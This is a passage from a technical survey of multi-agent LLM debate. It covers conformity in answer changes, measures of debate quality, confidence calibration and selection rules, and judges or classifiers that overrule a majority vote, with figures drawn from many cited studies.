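Some agents would also have changed their answers without reading anything. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured this with five GPT-4o agents on MMLU-Pro questions where the first answers differed. Simply asking an agent to reconsider changed 37% of its answers. Of the 3,277 answers that survived this, 960, or 29.3%, changed to another agent's answer when the agent could see what the others had chosen:

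| Change after seeing the others' answers | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 349 |
| Right to wrong | 295 |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 316 |

In this experiment, the corrections slightly outnumbered the new errors, the reverse of what Wynn and colleagues found with weaker models and more rounds. But the exchange did not improve the majority vote any more than reconsidering alone did. Across all 4,900 questions, the vote was right 76.2% of the time on first answers. It was right 77.35% of the time both after the agents reconsidered alone and after they read each other's full reasoning, which used 57% more tokens.

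Hao and colleagues also constructed groups of four peers with a known number of right answers. After reading the peers' answers, an agent was right 5.6% of the time when no peer was right, 14.0% with one right peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. The agent seldom answered correctly when one right peer faced three wrong ones, which is consistent with the majority influence that Estornell and Liu reported in 2024. A correct minority answer can therefore disappear well before the debate reaches consensus.

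An agent that gives way may still carry the information behind its original answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) used questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. After the agent answered "Madrid", three scripted peers all said "Rome". The share of agents that gave in ranged from 8% for Qwen3.5-4B to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. Ni and Zou then searched the models' internal activations for the middle step, here Spain. In agents that had just given the peers' answer, they found clear traces of it in three of the four models and barely any in Llama. These traces don't show that an agent still believed its first answer, but they do mean that a unanimous transcript can overstate how far the agents were persuaded.

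In the same study, Qwen3.5-4B gave in 89% of the time when Ni and Zou hid its own earlier answer, compared with 8% when it could see that answer. A system that summarises or trims the transcript should therefore keep each agent's own first answer in its prompt.

Signs of conformity are often visible in transcripts. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classified 2,677 transcripts in which the group settled on its answer in a flawed way, and 1,913 of them showed premature consensus. In 1,053, agents agreed because others did or treated the agreement itself as evidence. In 571, an early answer set the direction and later rounds never departed from it, and in 367 the agents stopped although evidence was missing.

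### Judging a debate without an answer key

All these error rates depend on knowing the right answer. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, looked for signs of a good debate on questions that have none. Their agents played city-planning stakeholders or US politicians and debated for up to five rounds. In each round, every agent gave a stance from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and an LLM judge gave its reasoning a quality score q between 0 and 1. Four measures describe how the stances moved:

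- **Engagement** is the average of q × |change in stance| over all agents and all rounds after the first.
- **Responsiveness** counts how often an agent moves closer to the average stance of the others in the previous round, with q as the weight of each move.
- **Influence asymmetry** shows whether one agent moves everyone else. An agent earns credit, again weighted by q, whenever another agent moves closer to its previous stance. If p is an agent's share of all the credit and A is the number of agents, the measure is 1 − H/log A, where H = −Σ p log p. It is 0 when all agents have equal influence and 1 when one agent has all of it.
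- **Balance** is high when opinions converge gradually. It equals (1 − largest drop in one round / total drop) × (1 − V/(T − 2)), where "drop" refers to the standard deviation of the stances, T is the number of rounds and V counts how often the spread switches between shrinking and growing. A spread that falls from 1.5 to 1.0, 0.5 and 0 scores 0.67. One that falls from 1.5 to 0 in a single round and stays there scores 0.

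Pitre and colleagues then showed people pairs of transcripts and asked which debate was better. The average of the four measures (with asymmetry reversed) matched people's preferences in 70% to 75% of cases, depending on the topic and the models. Scores from an LLM judge matched them in 56% to 63% of cases, and choosing by whether the agents had reached consensus matched them in 51% to 57%. Guessing would give 50%.

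On 100 MMLU-Pro questions, where the right answer is known, the rank correlation with correctness was 0.52 to 0.57 for the four measures together, 0.35 to 0.39 for the LLM judge and 0.17 to 0.20 for consensus. When the first majority was wrong, debates with high scores reached the right answer 74% of the time, and those with low scores 40%.

These results are good evidence against using consensus as a sign of quality, but weaker evidence for the new measures. Annotators were instructed to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, which are nearly the properties the measures calculate, so some of the match comes from the study's design. There were only 60 pairs per topic, so a lead of 12 percentage points over the LLM judge is about seven pairs. The recovery figures also partly reflect how the measures are defined, because a group that starts with a wrong majority can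 hardly recover unless agents change their answers, and changing answers is part of what engagement and responsiveness count.

Responsiveness has a further problem, because it rewards movement towards the group whatever the reason. Here are two invented debates about banning construction on the coast. They start with the same stances, and only one agent moves in each:

| Agent | Round 1 | Others' average in round 1 | Round 2 if C gives way | Round 2 if C persuades A |
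|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 2 | −0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| C | −2 | 1.5 | 1 | −2 |

In the first debate, C gives in to the majority. Its distance from the others' average shrinks from 3.5 to 0.5, so the move counts. If the judge gives C's explanation a q of 0.9, responsiveness averaged over the three agents is 0.3. In the second debate, C is in the minority but makes an argument good enough to change A's mind. A moves from 1 to −1, but both stances are 1 away from the others' average of 0, so the move does not count and responsiveness is 0.

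The quality score only partly prevents this, although a judge should give a low q to an agent that agrees without a reason. When Pitre and colleagues instructed agents to agree without evidence, responsiveness fell by 31%, compared with 79% when agents ignored each other. It may fall even less when an agent gives way with a fluent explanation, because the judge may mistake a well-written reason for a good one. The four measures are most useful for choosing which transcripts a person should read, and responsiveness should be interpreted together with influence asymmetry.

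### When disagreement is the result to report

Some questions have no single right answer for further debate to find. Two agents may agree that a post is an angry attack on a religious group, but one may want to remove it because of the harm while the other wants to keep it because it is political speech. They agree about the facts but disagree about how much each value should count. A consensus rule would make one of them give way, and the user would never learn that the case was contested.

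Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, propose comparing the agents' reasoning as well as their conclusions. They tested the idea with five agents that decided whether to keep or remove 600 social media items. The agents were copies of one model with prompts that stressed different concerns, such as harm or free expression. A program measured how similar their explanations were, which gives four combinations. The last column shows how much human annotators had disagreed about the same items, on a scale from 0 to 1:

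| Reasoning | Conclusions | Proposed action | Items | Human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Same | Decide automatically | 24 | 0.638 |
| Different | Same | Decide, and keep the different explanations | 118 | 0.351 |
| Different | Different | Get more context or debate further | 382 | 0.751 |
| Similar | Different | Send to a person | 76 | 0.782 |

The proposal treats similar reasoning with different conclusions as the clearest sign of a conflict over values. When the reasoning also differs, the agents may have understood the item differently, and more context could settle it. Human disagreement was highest in the first case, but only slightly, so the experiment gives little support for treating the two cases differently. The scheme also didn't predict contested items very well. People disagreed strongly on 40% of the items it flagged, compared with 33% of items flagged at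 random.

In the two rows where the agents agreed, people disagreed much less about items on which the agents' reasoning differed than about items on which it matched. Only 24 items had matching reasoning, but the scheme would decide them automatically. Agreement for different reasons looks like the better ground for stopping, at least when one model plays all the agents.

For a question about values, the system can report how the agents split and the best reason on each side. An average stance of 0 could mean that every agent is neutral, or that half strongly agree and half strongly disagree, and a city council, for example, would want to know which.

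### Checks to run before stopping

It helps to record every agent's answer and reasoning before any exchange. If the first answers already agree and rest on different evidence, there is little reason to continue the debate. If they all depend on one document, checking that document is more useful than another round. On difficult material, searching for evidence against the answer is also worthwhile, as in the medical experiment.

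If the agents agreed only after reading each other's answers, the decision to stop should take into account how many of them switched. Suppose the tank debate ends with all three agents on 160, but their first answers split two to one and C gave up the right answer to join the majority. C's switch adds no independent support for 160 beyond the original two votes.

On a test set with known answers, a designer can count switches from right to wrong, from wrong to right and between wrong answers. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) gives a useful summary figure, the disagreement collapse rate. Among debates that began with a disagreement and at least one right answer, it is the share that did not end with everyone right. Without known answers, the designer can still count moves towards and away from the first majority. In both cases, a second run in which agents reconsider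 without reading any messages shows how many switches would have happened anyway.

The last thing to check is the reason the agent gave for each switch. "Tuesday's loss applies to the 180 litres left after Monday" is a step that someone can verify, whereas "The other two agents agree on 160" gives no new reason to believe the answer. A specific reason can persuade an agent even when it is wrong. On questions where GPT-4o was prone to being misled, Hao and colleagues found that it adopted a peer's wrong answer 64% of the time when the peer only stated it, and 87% when the peer added a plausible but false explanation. The system therefore has to check the step that changed the agent's mind, using a program, a source document or a person. If it can't, it should treat the question as still disputed, and either return the result of the vote on the first answers or pass the disagreement on.

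## Selecting messages by confidence

When agents still disagree at the end of a debate, their confidence looks like a natural way to choose between them. It can also play a part much earlier. In the tank debate, A and B proposed 160 litres with stated confidence of 0.9 and 0.8, and C proposed 162 with 0.7. A designer could use these scores in five ways:

- The most confident agent writes the next message. Here that is A.
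- Each vote counts in proportion to its score, so 160 gets 1.7 and 162 gets 0.7.
- The system drops every message below a cutoff. A cutoff of 0.75 removes C's.
- Agents see each other's scores and decide how much to trust each message. C would see that A is surer than C is.
- One agent answers first, and the others join only if its score is low. If A goes first, the system never calls B or C.

All five favour the wrong answer here because the correct agent is the least confident. How often this happens depends on the model and the task.

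### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can have good calibration but no discrimination, or the reverse. For example, suppose two hypothetical agents each answer ten questions and get six right. Agent D reports a confidence of 0.6 every time. It is perfectly calibrated, because 60% of its answers are right, but its AUROC is 0.5, because its right and wrong answers get the same score. Agent E reports 0.95 for every right answer and 0.90 for every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, but it is poorly calibrated, because its average confidence is 0.93 and only 60% of its answers are right.

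A confidence cutoff of 0.7 fails for both agents because it drops all of D's answers and keeps all of E's. Picking the highest-scoring answers works perfectly for E because this method depends only on the order of the scores.

Weighted voting depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. When two of three agents agree, the third can outvote them only if its score exceeds the sum of theirs. This can't happen if all three scores are above 0.5, so the weighted vote then matches a majority vote. Weighting votes by log-odds makes differences in confidence count for more. On a question with two options, a calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Two independent agents with scores of 0.7 have odds of 2.33 to 1 each, or 5.4 to 1 combined, so the more confident agent outvotes them.

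Agents are rarely independent, though. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) combined the log-odds of two debating agents and fitted a discount factor for evidence that both agents had counted. The best factor was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. If two agents agree, each with confidence 0.8, their combined confidence is 0.94 if they are independent and 0.86 with the median discount.

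AUROC can also mislead when it pools answers to different questions, because choosing between messages requires scores that separate right from wrong answers to the same question. If three agents all report 0.9 on easy questions and 0.5 on hard ones, right answers will tend to have higher scores than wrong ones, so the AUROC will be high. But the three scores on any one question are equal and give no reason to prefer one agent.

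### An audit of 4,181 maths problems

*What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies debates in which the most confident agent speaks next. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b worked on each of 4,181 olympiad-style problems. Before every turn, each agent privately reported a proposed answer and a confidence score, and the agent with the highest score then wrote a message for the others to read.

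The agents reported 79% confidence on average, but only 52% of their 23,391 proposed answers were right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 10 points on the easiest of ten difficulty levels and 31 to 41 points on the hardest five. Confidence scores still tended to be somewhat higher for right answers than for wrong ones, with a pooled AUROC of 0.72.

Jiang and colleagues then applied other selection rules to the same stored answers. A random choice among the valid answers was right in 49.0% of turns, majority voting in 49.6%, the most confident agent in 49.7% and a confidence-weighted vote in 50.1%. All five fixed rules they tried were within 1.1 points of each other, while a perfect rule would have reached 54.9%.

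Selecting by confidence gained less than one point over a random choice, even though confidence had an AUROC of 0.72. In 45% of these turns, every answer in the pool was wrong, so no rule could have selected a right one. In most of the rest, the three copies agreed. Only 1,184 of 11,122 turns had both right and wrong answers to choose from. Within those turns, confidence ranked the right answer above the wrong one 57% of the time, if ties count as half. About a third of the comparisons were ties.

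A better predictor of correctness did not help either. Jiang and colleagues trained one with an AUROC of 0.81, but using it to select messages gave a right answer in 49.9% of turns. Its most useful input was the round number, which is the same for every agent in a turn and so cannot by itself distinguish their messages.

They repeated the audit with a second model, Gemma 4 31B, and with multiple-choice biology questions. Except for AUROC, the figures are percentages:

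| | gpt-oss, maths | gpt-oss, biology | Gemma, biology | Gemma, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean stated confidence | 79.0 | 72.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |
| Accuracy of proposed answers | 51.8 | 59.3 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Turns where the most confident agent was right | 49.7 | 53.2 | 39.9 | 36.2 |
| Turns where a random choice was right | 49.0 | 56.9 | 45.5 | 47.4 |
| Turns where at least one agent was right | 54.9 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.6 |

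With Gemma, choosing the most confident agent did 5.6 points worse than a random choice on biology and 11.2 points worse on maths. Pooled AUROC can look usable even when choosing by confidence does worse than choosing at random. With gpt-oss on biology it was 0.64, but the most confident agent was right 3.7 points less often than a random one. Jiang and colleagues give no margins of error for the three added settings, so the smaller gaps could be partly noise.

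### What recalibration can fix

Overconfidence is easy to correct. Jiang and colleagues used isotonic regression, which replaces each raw score with the accuracy of answers that had similar scores, while ensuring that a higher raw score never gets a lower corrected score. On problems not used to fit the regression, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 27.8 points to 0.8.

This changes what a cutoff means. Jiang and colleagues found that a cutoff of 0.7 on the raw scores keeps 75% of the answers, of which 59% are right. On the recalibrated scores it keeps 14%, of which 91% are right. Per 1,000 answers, that comes to roughly:

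| Cutoff | Kept | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Right answers dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 520 | 480 | 0 |
| Raw score of at least 0.7 | 750 | 440 | 310 | 80 |
| Recalibrated score of at least 0.7 | 140 | 130 | 10 | 390 |

The stricter filter suits a system that accepts some answers without review. It is a poor way to choose which messages other agents read, because it discards three quarters of the right answers, as well as low-confidence messages with wrong answers but useful reasoning.

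Recalibration added no information here. It preserves the order of the scores, apart from creating ties, so a higher cutoff on the raw scores would have kept mostly the same answers.

For the same reason, recalibration can't supply a useful ranking if the raw scores lack one. Suppose equal numbers of answers have scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and are right 60%, 50% and 40% of the time. The new scores can't fall as the old ones rise, so the best fit gives all three groups 0.5. Something close to this happened with Gemma on maths. Its recalibrated scores averaged about 0.49, equal to its accuracy, and the calibration gap shrank to 0.1 points. But the AUROC was 0.53, so the scores were almost useless for choosing an agent.

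When the agents are different models, however, recalibrating each one separately can improve comparisons between them. If one model is right 60% of the time when it reports a confidence of 0.95, and another is right 85% of the time when it reports 0.80, recalibration ranks the second model's message above the first's. The order of messages from the same model stays the same.

### When the speaker changes its answer

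In the debates that Jiang and colleagues studied, an agent won its turn with one answer and then wrote its message in a separate call to the model. In the main maths setting, the answer in the message differed from the first answer in 20.4% of 9,436 cases.

One number theory problem had the answer 27. The agents privately proposed 27, 24 and 30, each with a confidence of 78 out of 100. The program broke the tie by choosing the first agent, which had the right answer. That agent then worked through the problem again and published 24. It couldn't see the other agents' private answers, so it had not copied the 24 from one of them. (The group did reach 27 in the next round.)

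Most changes were of this kind. In 62% of them, the new answer matched no earlier answer the speaker could see, and Jiang and colleagues classified it as an echo of another agent in only 12%. The changes lowered the accuracy of the spoken answers by 1.7 points overall, but in the other three settings they raised it by 0.9 to 12.2 points. The largest gain was with Gemma on maths, where a second attempt may have offset some of the harm from choosing the wrong speaker.

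A confidence score for the private answer is therefore of little use for judging a message that contains a different answer. The simplest remedy is to ask for the reasoning, answer and confidence in a single call and pass on that output unchanged. Where a second attempt helps, as it did with Gemma, the system should ask for a new score along with the new answer.

### Letting agents see each other's confidence

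In ReConcile, a 2023 round-table system, agents saw each other's confidence scores during the discussion and then took a confidence-weighted vote. On 100 commonsense questions, Chen and colleagues reached 79.0% accuracy with the full system and 77.7% without confidence. That difference is about one question, and smaller than the variation between runs. Replacing the three different models with copies of ChatGPT reduced accuracy much more, to 72.2%. The agents had reached consensus on every question by the third round, so the weights can't have mattered much in the final vote. If confidence helped, it probably did so during the discussion.

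Lin and Hooi (2025) provide better evidence in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*. In their system, ConfMAD, GPT-4o-mini debated either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4. Each message included the agent's stated confidence as a score from 0 to 100, and agents were prompted to pay special attention to these scores. At the end, the system returned the more confident agent's answer. Across four tests and both pairs of models, average accuracy was 72.7% without scores, 75.1% with raw scores and 76.3% with recalibrated scores.

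Part of this gain comes from breaking ties. With only two agents, a majority vote can't resolve a disagreement, so the version without scores picked an answer at random. The individual agents also improved. On a set of mixed reasoning tasks, the accuracy of Llama's own final answers rose from 69.3% to 75.0%, so the scores seem to have changed how the debate affected its answers. On difficult arithmetic, however, Phi-4 alone reached 76.0% accuracy, higher than every version of the debate, with or without scores.

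Lin and Hooi also show why confidence scores from different models need a common scale. They looked at MMLU questions that only one of GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 answered correctly and on which the two models' confidence scores differed. Using raw scores from token probabilities, the correct agent was more confident in 61% of first answers, but in only 27% of the disagreements left after one round of debate. Recalibrating the scores raised these figures to 67% and 57%, and final accuracy rose from 80.1% to 83.5%.

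The benefit may not carry over to other tasks. Elahi and colleagues reran ConfMAD with pairs of smaller open models on five tasks and scored them by weighted F1, an accuracy measure that accounts for how common each label is. ConfMAD scored just over 4 points higher than the best single agent on MMLU, but 3 to 8 points lower on yes/no reading questions, hate speech detection and two tests of recognising a writer's stance. Ordinary debate came within a point of ConfMAD on every task, so the confidence scores had little effect on these losses.

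Using confidence more cautiously avoided most of the damage. In Elahi and colleagues' gated method, an agent keeps its first answer unless its confidence rises by more than a fitted amount during the debate. The system then combines the two agents' resulting answers and scores. The method stayed within one point of the best single agent on the reading and stance tasks, and gained 1.6 to 3.4 points on hate speech and MMLU.

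Visible confidence scores can also cause what *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) calls "overconfidence cascades". One agent's unjustified certainty can persuade a second, whose higher score then persuades a third.

### Training agents to report and use confidence

The counting model of debate can show why informative scores should help. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* changes only what each answer adds to the count, using its confidence score instead of 1.

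Suppose three agents again start with counts of 2 for the right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and that right answers come with a score of 0.9 and wrong ones with 0.6. If two of the three answers are right, the new counts are 2 + 1.8 = 3.8 and 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, and the belief is 3.8/5.4, or 0.70. Averaging over all four possible outcomes gives:

| Score of right answers | Score of wrong answers | Average belief after one round |
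|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.699 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.633 |

The paper proves the general result that expected belief in the right answer rises if more confident answers are more often right. The belief is then a submartingale, meaning its expected next value is at least its present one. In the last row, wrong answers instead have the higher confidence scores, and debate makes the agents worse on average. The theorem assumes that the scores are informative and that the agents reading them give them the right weight.

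The researchers used reinforcement learning to teach agents both skills. Agents earned one reward for right answers and another for accurate confidence scores. If w is the stated confidence, the second reward is proportional to log(w) when the answer is right and log(1 − w) when it is wrong. This reward is highest on average when w equals the agent's actual chance of being right, so overstating confidence lowers the average reward.

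Five trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 75.5% over six benchmarks, compared with 74.3% for a majority vote of untrained copies and 70.3% for ordinary debate. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 70.9%, 68.5% and 66.7%. Some of the gain over voting comes from training in general, so a fairer comparison is with agents that learned to combine answers without the confidence reward. When both groups started debating from a deliberately varied set of answers, the agents trained with the confidence reward scored 2.0 points higher with Qwen and 0.9 points higher with Llama.

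The trained agents also did better than the vote on two benchmarks they were not trained on. On GPQA, Llama's score rose from 29.0% to 35.2%. This suggests the skill transfers to some extent, although both models are small and each debate used copies of a single model.

### Keeping the most confident solutions

Some of the largest gains come from filtering many solutions by one model before any agent reads another's. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, introduced a method called DeepConf that calculates confidence from token probabilities. At each position, it takes the k most likely tokens and calculates

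C = −(1/k) · Σ log P(j), summed over those k tokens

C is high when the model assigns most of the probability to one token, because the alternatives then have very low probabilities. With k = 2, C is 2.31 for probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01, and 0.69 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5.

An average over a whole solution can hide one weak stretch, so Fu and colleagues also scored parts of it. One version uses the last 2,048 tokens, and another the weakest tenth of all the overlapping windows. They sampled 512 solutions per problem, kept the most confident 10% or 90%, and took a confidence-weighted vote. Here are some of the results for competition maths, in per cent, with confidence taken from the last 2,048 tokens in the final column:

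| Model and contest | Plain vote | Weighted vote, all solutions | Weighted vote, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Weighting alone never changed accuracy by more than 0.4 points, probably because the scores were too close together. Keeping the top 10% raised accuracy in 11 of the 14 model-test combinations and lowered it in three. Most of the improvement came from DeepSeek-8B. Each contest has only 30 problems, so GPT-OSS's rise from 97.0% to 99.9% amounts to less than one problem.

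The losses occur when a model is confidently wrong, because the filter then discards solutions with the right answers. Keeping 90% of the solutions was safer. In the same 14 combinations, it never fell more than about one point below the plain vote, but it gained much less.

DeepConf can also save computation. It completes 16 solutions to a problem, uses their confidence to set a cutoff, and stops any later solution as soon as its confidence drops below that cutoff. With the 10% setting, this used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than the full vote, and accuracy changed by −0.9 to +7.8 points. The later method in *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) lets solutions branch from a shared beginning and then takes a plain majority vote.

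DeepConf avoids two of the difficulties described above. Its cutoff is relative to other solutions to the same problem, so calibration doesn't matter, and all the scores come from one model, so they share a scale. The method still needs confidence to rank solutions correctly within a problem. It also needs a large pool, because the top 10% of five messages is less than one message.

A confident solution may still be poorly reasoned, which matters if other agents will read the reasoning. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) compared nine open models on six benchmarks and found that choosing the most confident solutions can improve or degrade reasoning quality, depending on the model.

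### Confidence as a trigger for debate

A system can also use confidence to decide whether to hold a debate at all. This requires a different kind of discrimination, because the score has to separate questions that one agent gets right from questions it gets wrong. Pooled AUROC is a suitable measure of this.

In the method of Yoa and colleagues, a leader answers alone and the system checks the token probabilities in its answer. If any of them is too low, or the model was too undecided between tokens, the leader consults other agents one at a time until its confidence is high enough or no further step remains. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on 500 maths problems, the results were:

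| Method | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 80.0 | 700 |
| Vote over seven answers | 86.4 | 5,200 |
| Debate among three agents | 74.8 | 11,800 |
| Debate only when the leader is uncertain | 87.2 | 1,100 |

This method's lead over voting is small, and with GPT-4.1-mini it was only 0.4 points on the same problems. Its token savings are the stronger argument for it.

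Restricting debate to uncertain cases also limits the harm it can do. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) used debate to classify how the parts of an argument relate. Debating every case changed 249 predictions for the better and 236 for the worse. Debating only the least certain 14% produced a net gain. Where the system was already confident, 62% of the changes from debate were for the worse.

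Any such trigger fails when an agent is confident but wrong. When Yoa and colleagues checked their scores on maths problems, 85.5% of the most confident answers were right, compared with 50.9% of the least confident. A trigger based on this score would therefore leave the errors in the most confident group, about one in seven answers, uncorrected.

Disagreement between agents can also trigger debate. This needs no confidence score, but at least two agents have to answer every question. When Elahi and colleagues allowed debate only if two agents' first answers differed, the average loss from debate on yes/no reading questions shrank from 4.8 points to 0.2. On MMLU, where debate helped, the gain fell from 4.4 points to 3.1.

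### Testing a score before using it

All these methods depend on one condition, which is that confidence tracks correctness on the task at hand. The comparison that matters depends on how the system will use the score:

| Use | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Choosing who speaks | How often the right agent outscores a wrong one on the same question |
| Weighting votes | On how many questions the weighted and plain votes differ, and which is right more often |
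| Dropping messages | The share of messages kept, their accuracy, and the right answers lost |
| Informing other agents | Accuracy of complete debates with and without visible scores |
| Starting a debate | Pooled AUROC, and the share of all errors that fall above the cutoff |

A designer can make all of these measurements, except the comparison of complete debates, from stored first answers without running a new debate. The designer should also test random selection and a plain vote on the stored answers, because a confidence rule is worth using only if it beats both. If the agents are different models, each one needs its own recalibration on questions outside the test set.

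A few hundred questions may not be enough to judge a rule for choosing between agents, because only questions that some agents get right and others get wrong can test it. In the gpt-oss maths debates, these made up 11% of the total. At that rate, 300 questions would include about 32 of them, and a 60% success rate measured on those 32 would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way. With 3,000 questions, the margin would be about 5 points.

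Offline results can't show the full effect of a rule that changes what agents read, since different messages lead to different replies. A rule that passes the first tests needs a trial in complete debates that records whether each published answer matches the one that earned the score. The designer should repeat the tests for each new model or kind of question, because in the audit by Jiang and colleagues, the same gpt-oss model's confidence was slightly better than a random choice on maths and clearly worse on biology.

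## Using judges and classifiers to overrule a majority

The agents' confidence is seldom a good guide to which of them to believe. A separate LLM judge or classifier can instead examine the debate and decide whether the majority answer should stand. Classifiers here are small statistical models trained on past debates.

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy could be gained by overruling the majority only when it is wrong and the outvoted agent is right. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions from six benchmarks. Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice. The debate ended in a 2:1 split on 686 questions, and the outvoted agent was right on 175 of them. Majority voting was 74.3% accurate, and overruling it in exactly those 175 cases would have raised accuracy to 84.3%.

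The minority was right in 47% of the splits on commonsense questions but in only 14% on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to. It wasn't right more than half the time on any of the six benchmarks.

### What a wrong flip costs

A flip replaces the majority answer with the minority's. He and colleagues judge a rule by its net gain:

net gain = (correct flips − wrong flips) / all questions

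A flip replaces the majority's answer with the minority's, and it counts as correct only if the minority was right. A flip from one wrong answer to another counts as wrong, even though it does no harm. Flip precision is the share of flips that are correct, and the classifier's was 81.2%. Out of 100 such flips, about 81 correct an error and at most 19 create one, for a net gain of at least 62 right answers. At 50% precision, the net gain could be zero.

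The classifier made only 48 flips, so its net gain was 30 questions, or 1.7 percentage points of the 10 available. The table compares it with other rules on the same debates:

| Rule | Correct flips | Wrong flips | Flip precision (%) | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | 25.5 | −19.2 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | 42.7 | −1.4 |
| Logistic regression on the same features | 24 | 12 | 66.7 | +0.7 |
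| Classifier without GPT-4o's features | 32 | 7 | 82.1 | +1.4 |
| Full classifier | 39 | 9 | 81.2 | +1.7 |

### A classifier trained on debate records

The classifier's input is a set of 22 features of each debate:

- Ten describe how the agents argued, such as how often they changed position, whether the minority held out, and how many endorsements each side's reasoning received.
- Four describe the voting, such as the number of different answers before the debate.
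- Eight come from GPT-4o, which compares the two sides without knowing the right answer. It scores each side's reasoning from 1 to 5 and notes, for example, whether the minority found an error in the majority's logic.

LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees, estimates the probability that the minority is right. The system overrules the majority only if this estimate exceeds a threshold. For each benchmark, He and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest net gain while preserving at least 95% of the correct majorities. The chosen thresholds were between 0.60 and 0.94.

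The classifier relied most on the endorsement counts. A majority is less trustworthy when its reasoning attracts hardly more support than the minority's. Removing the four voting features did no harm, probably because two of them never vary in this experiment, where every 2:1 split has a margin of one vote and two final answers.

Using GPT-4o is awkward for a method meant to avoid the errors that language models share. But removing GPT-4o's eight features only reduced the net gain from 1.7 to 1.4 points, so most of the gain does not depend on them.

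The thresholds are a more serious problem. The researchers trained the classifier on four fifths of the splits and predicted the remaining fifth, rotating until every split had a prediction. This kept each split out of the training data for its own prediction, but they used the same predictions both to pick the thresholds and to report the results. One benchmark had only 33 splits, few enough for a threshold to fit them by luck. With a single threshold for all six benchmarks, the best net gain was 1.1 points, or about 19 questions instead of 30. Any single threshold from 0.61 to 0.95 still gave a gain, so the effect is probably real but smaller than reported.

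The school maths results also look odd, because the majority was right on only 70.8% of these questions, while five copies of a much smaller Qwen model reached 94.0% on the same benchmark in Choi and colleagues' experiments. The sample may be unusually hard, or the program may have failed to match equivalent answers. School maths accounted for 11 of the 39 correct flips and none of the wrong ones. The net gain on the other five benchmarks is 1.2 points.

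### Why the judge lowered accuracy

As a judge, GPT-4o read the whole transcript and chose an answer by the quality of the reasoning, ignoring the number of votes. It recovered a correct minority answer in 70 cases, compared with the classifier's 39, but it also made 94 wrong flips. He et al. conclude that the judge shares the debaters' blind spots.

A simpler explanation may be that the minority was right in 175 splits and not right in 511. To have a positive net gain, a rule must therefore flip the 175 at more than 2.9 times (511/175) the rate at which it flips the 511. The judge flipped 40.0% of the 175 and 18.4% of the 511, a ratio of 2.2. It told right minorities from wrong ones better than chance, but not well enough to make up for ignoring a 2:1 vote. The classifier flipped 22.3% and 1.8%, a ratio of nearly 13, because its threshold restricted it to the clearest cases. The judge could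 not be restricted in this way because it returned only an answer.

A rule needs a ratio of 1.1 on the commonsense questions and 6.1 on WinoGrande. A judge with a ratio of 2.2 on both would raise accuracy on the commonsense questions and lower it on WinoGrande.

The judge may not have lowered accuracy overall, because on most of these benchmarks both sides of a split can be wrong. If more than 24 of its 94 wrong flips replaced one wrong answer with another, it raised accuracy. Some of the classifier's nine wrong flips may also have made no difference to accuracy.

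### Combining a judge with the vote

Other experiments have found judges useful. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write many independent solutions to 16,278 questions and then rank them in pools of eight. A majority vote was right 63.8% of the time, and the judge's first choice was right 69.0% of the time. The best rule weighted votes by how highly the judge ranked each solution, and it was right about 70.9% of the time. This agrees with the arithmetic above, since the vote count and the judge's opinion are both evidence, and ignoring either loses information.

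The judge's value depended on how many solutions in the pool were right. In pools of six, its first choice beat the vote by 40.1 points when exactly one solution was right, but lost to it by 4.0 points when two or more were. The judge's advantage also shrank as pools grew, from 13.5 points with two solutions to zero with 16. On the questions that DeepSeek got right least often, the judge ranked wrong solutions above right ones more often than not.

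A trained verifier can show the same pattern. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) had one choose among 32 answers to each of a set of school maths problems, where every set of answers included both right and wrong ones. The verifier chose correctly on 76.5% of the problems, against 75.4% for majority voting. But on problems where right answers were in the majority, voting scored 99.7% and the verifier 92.7%, so the verifier lost most of what it had gained on the harder problems.

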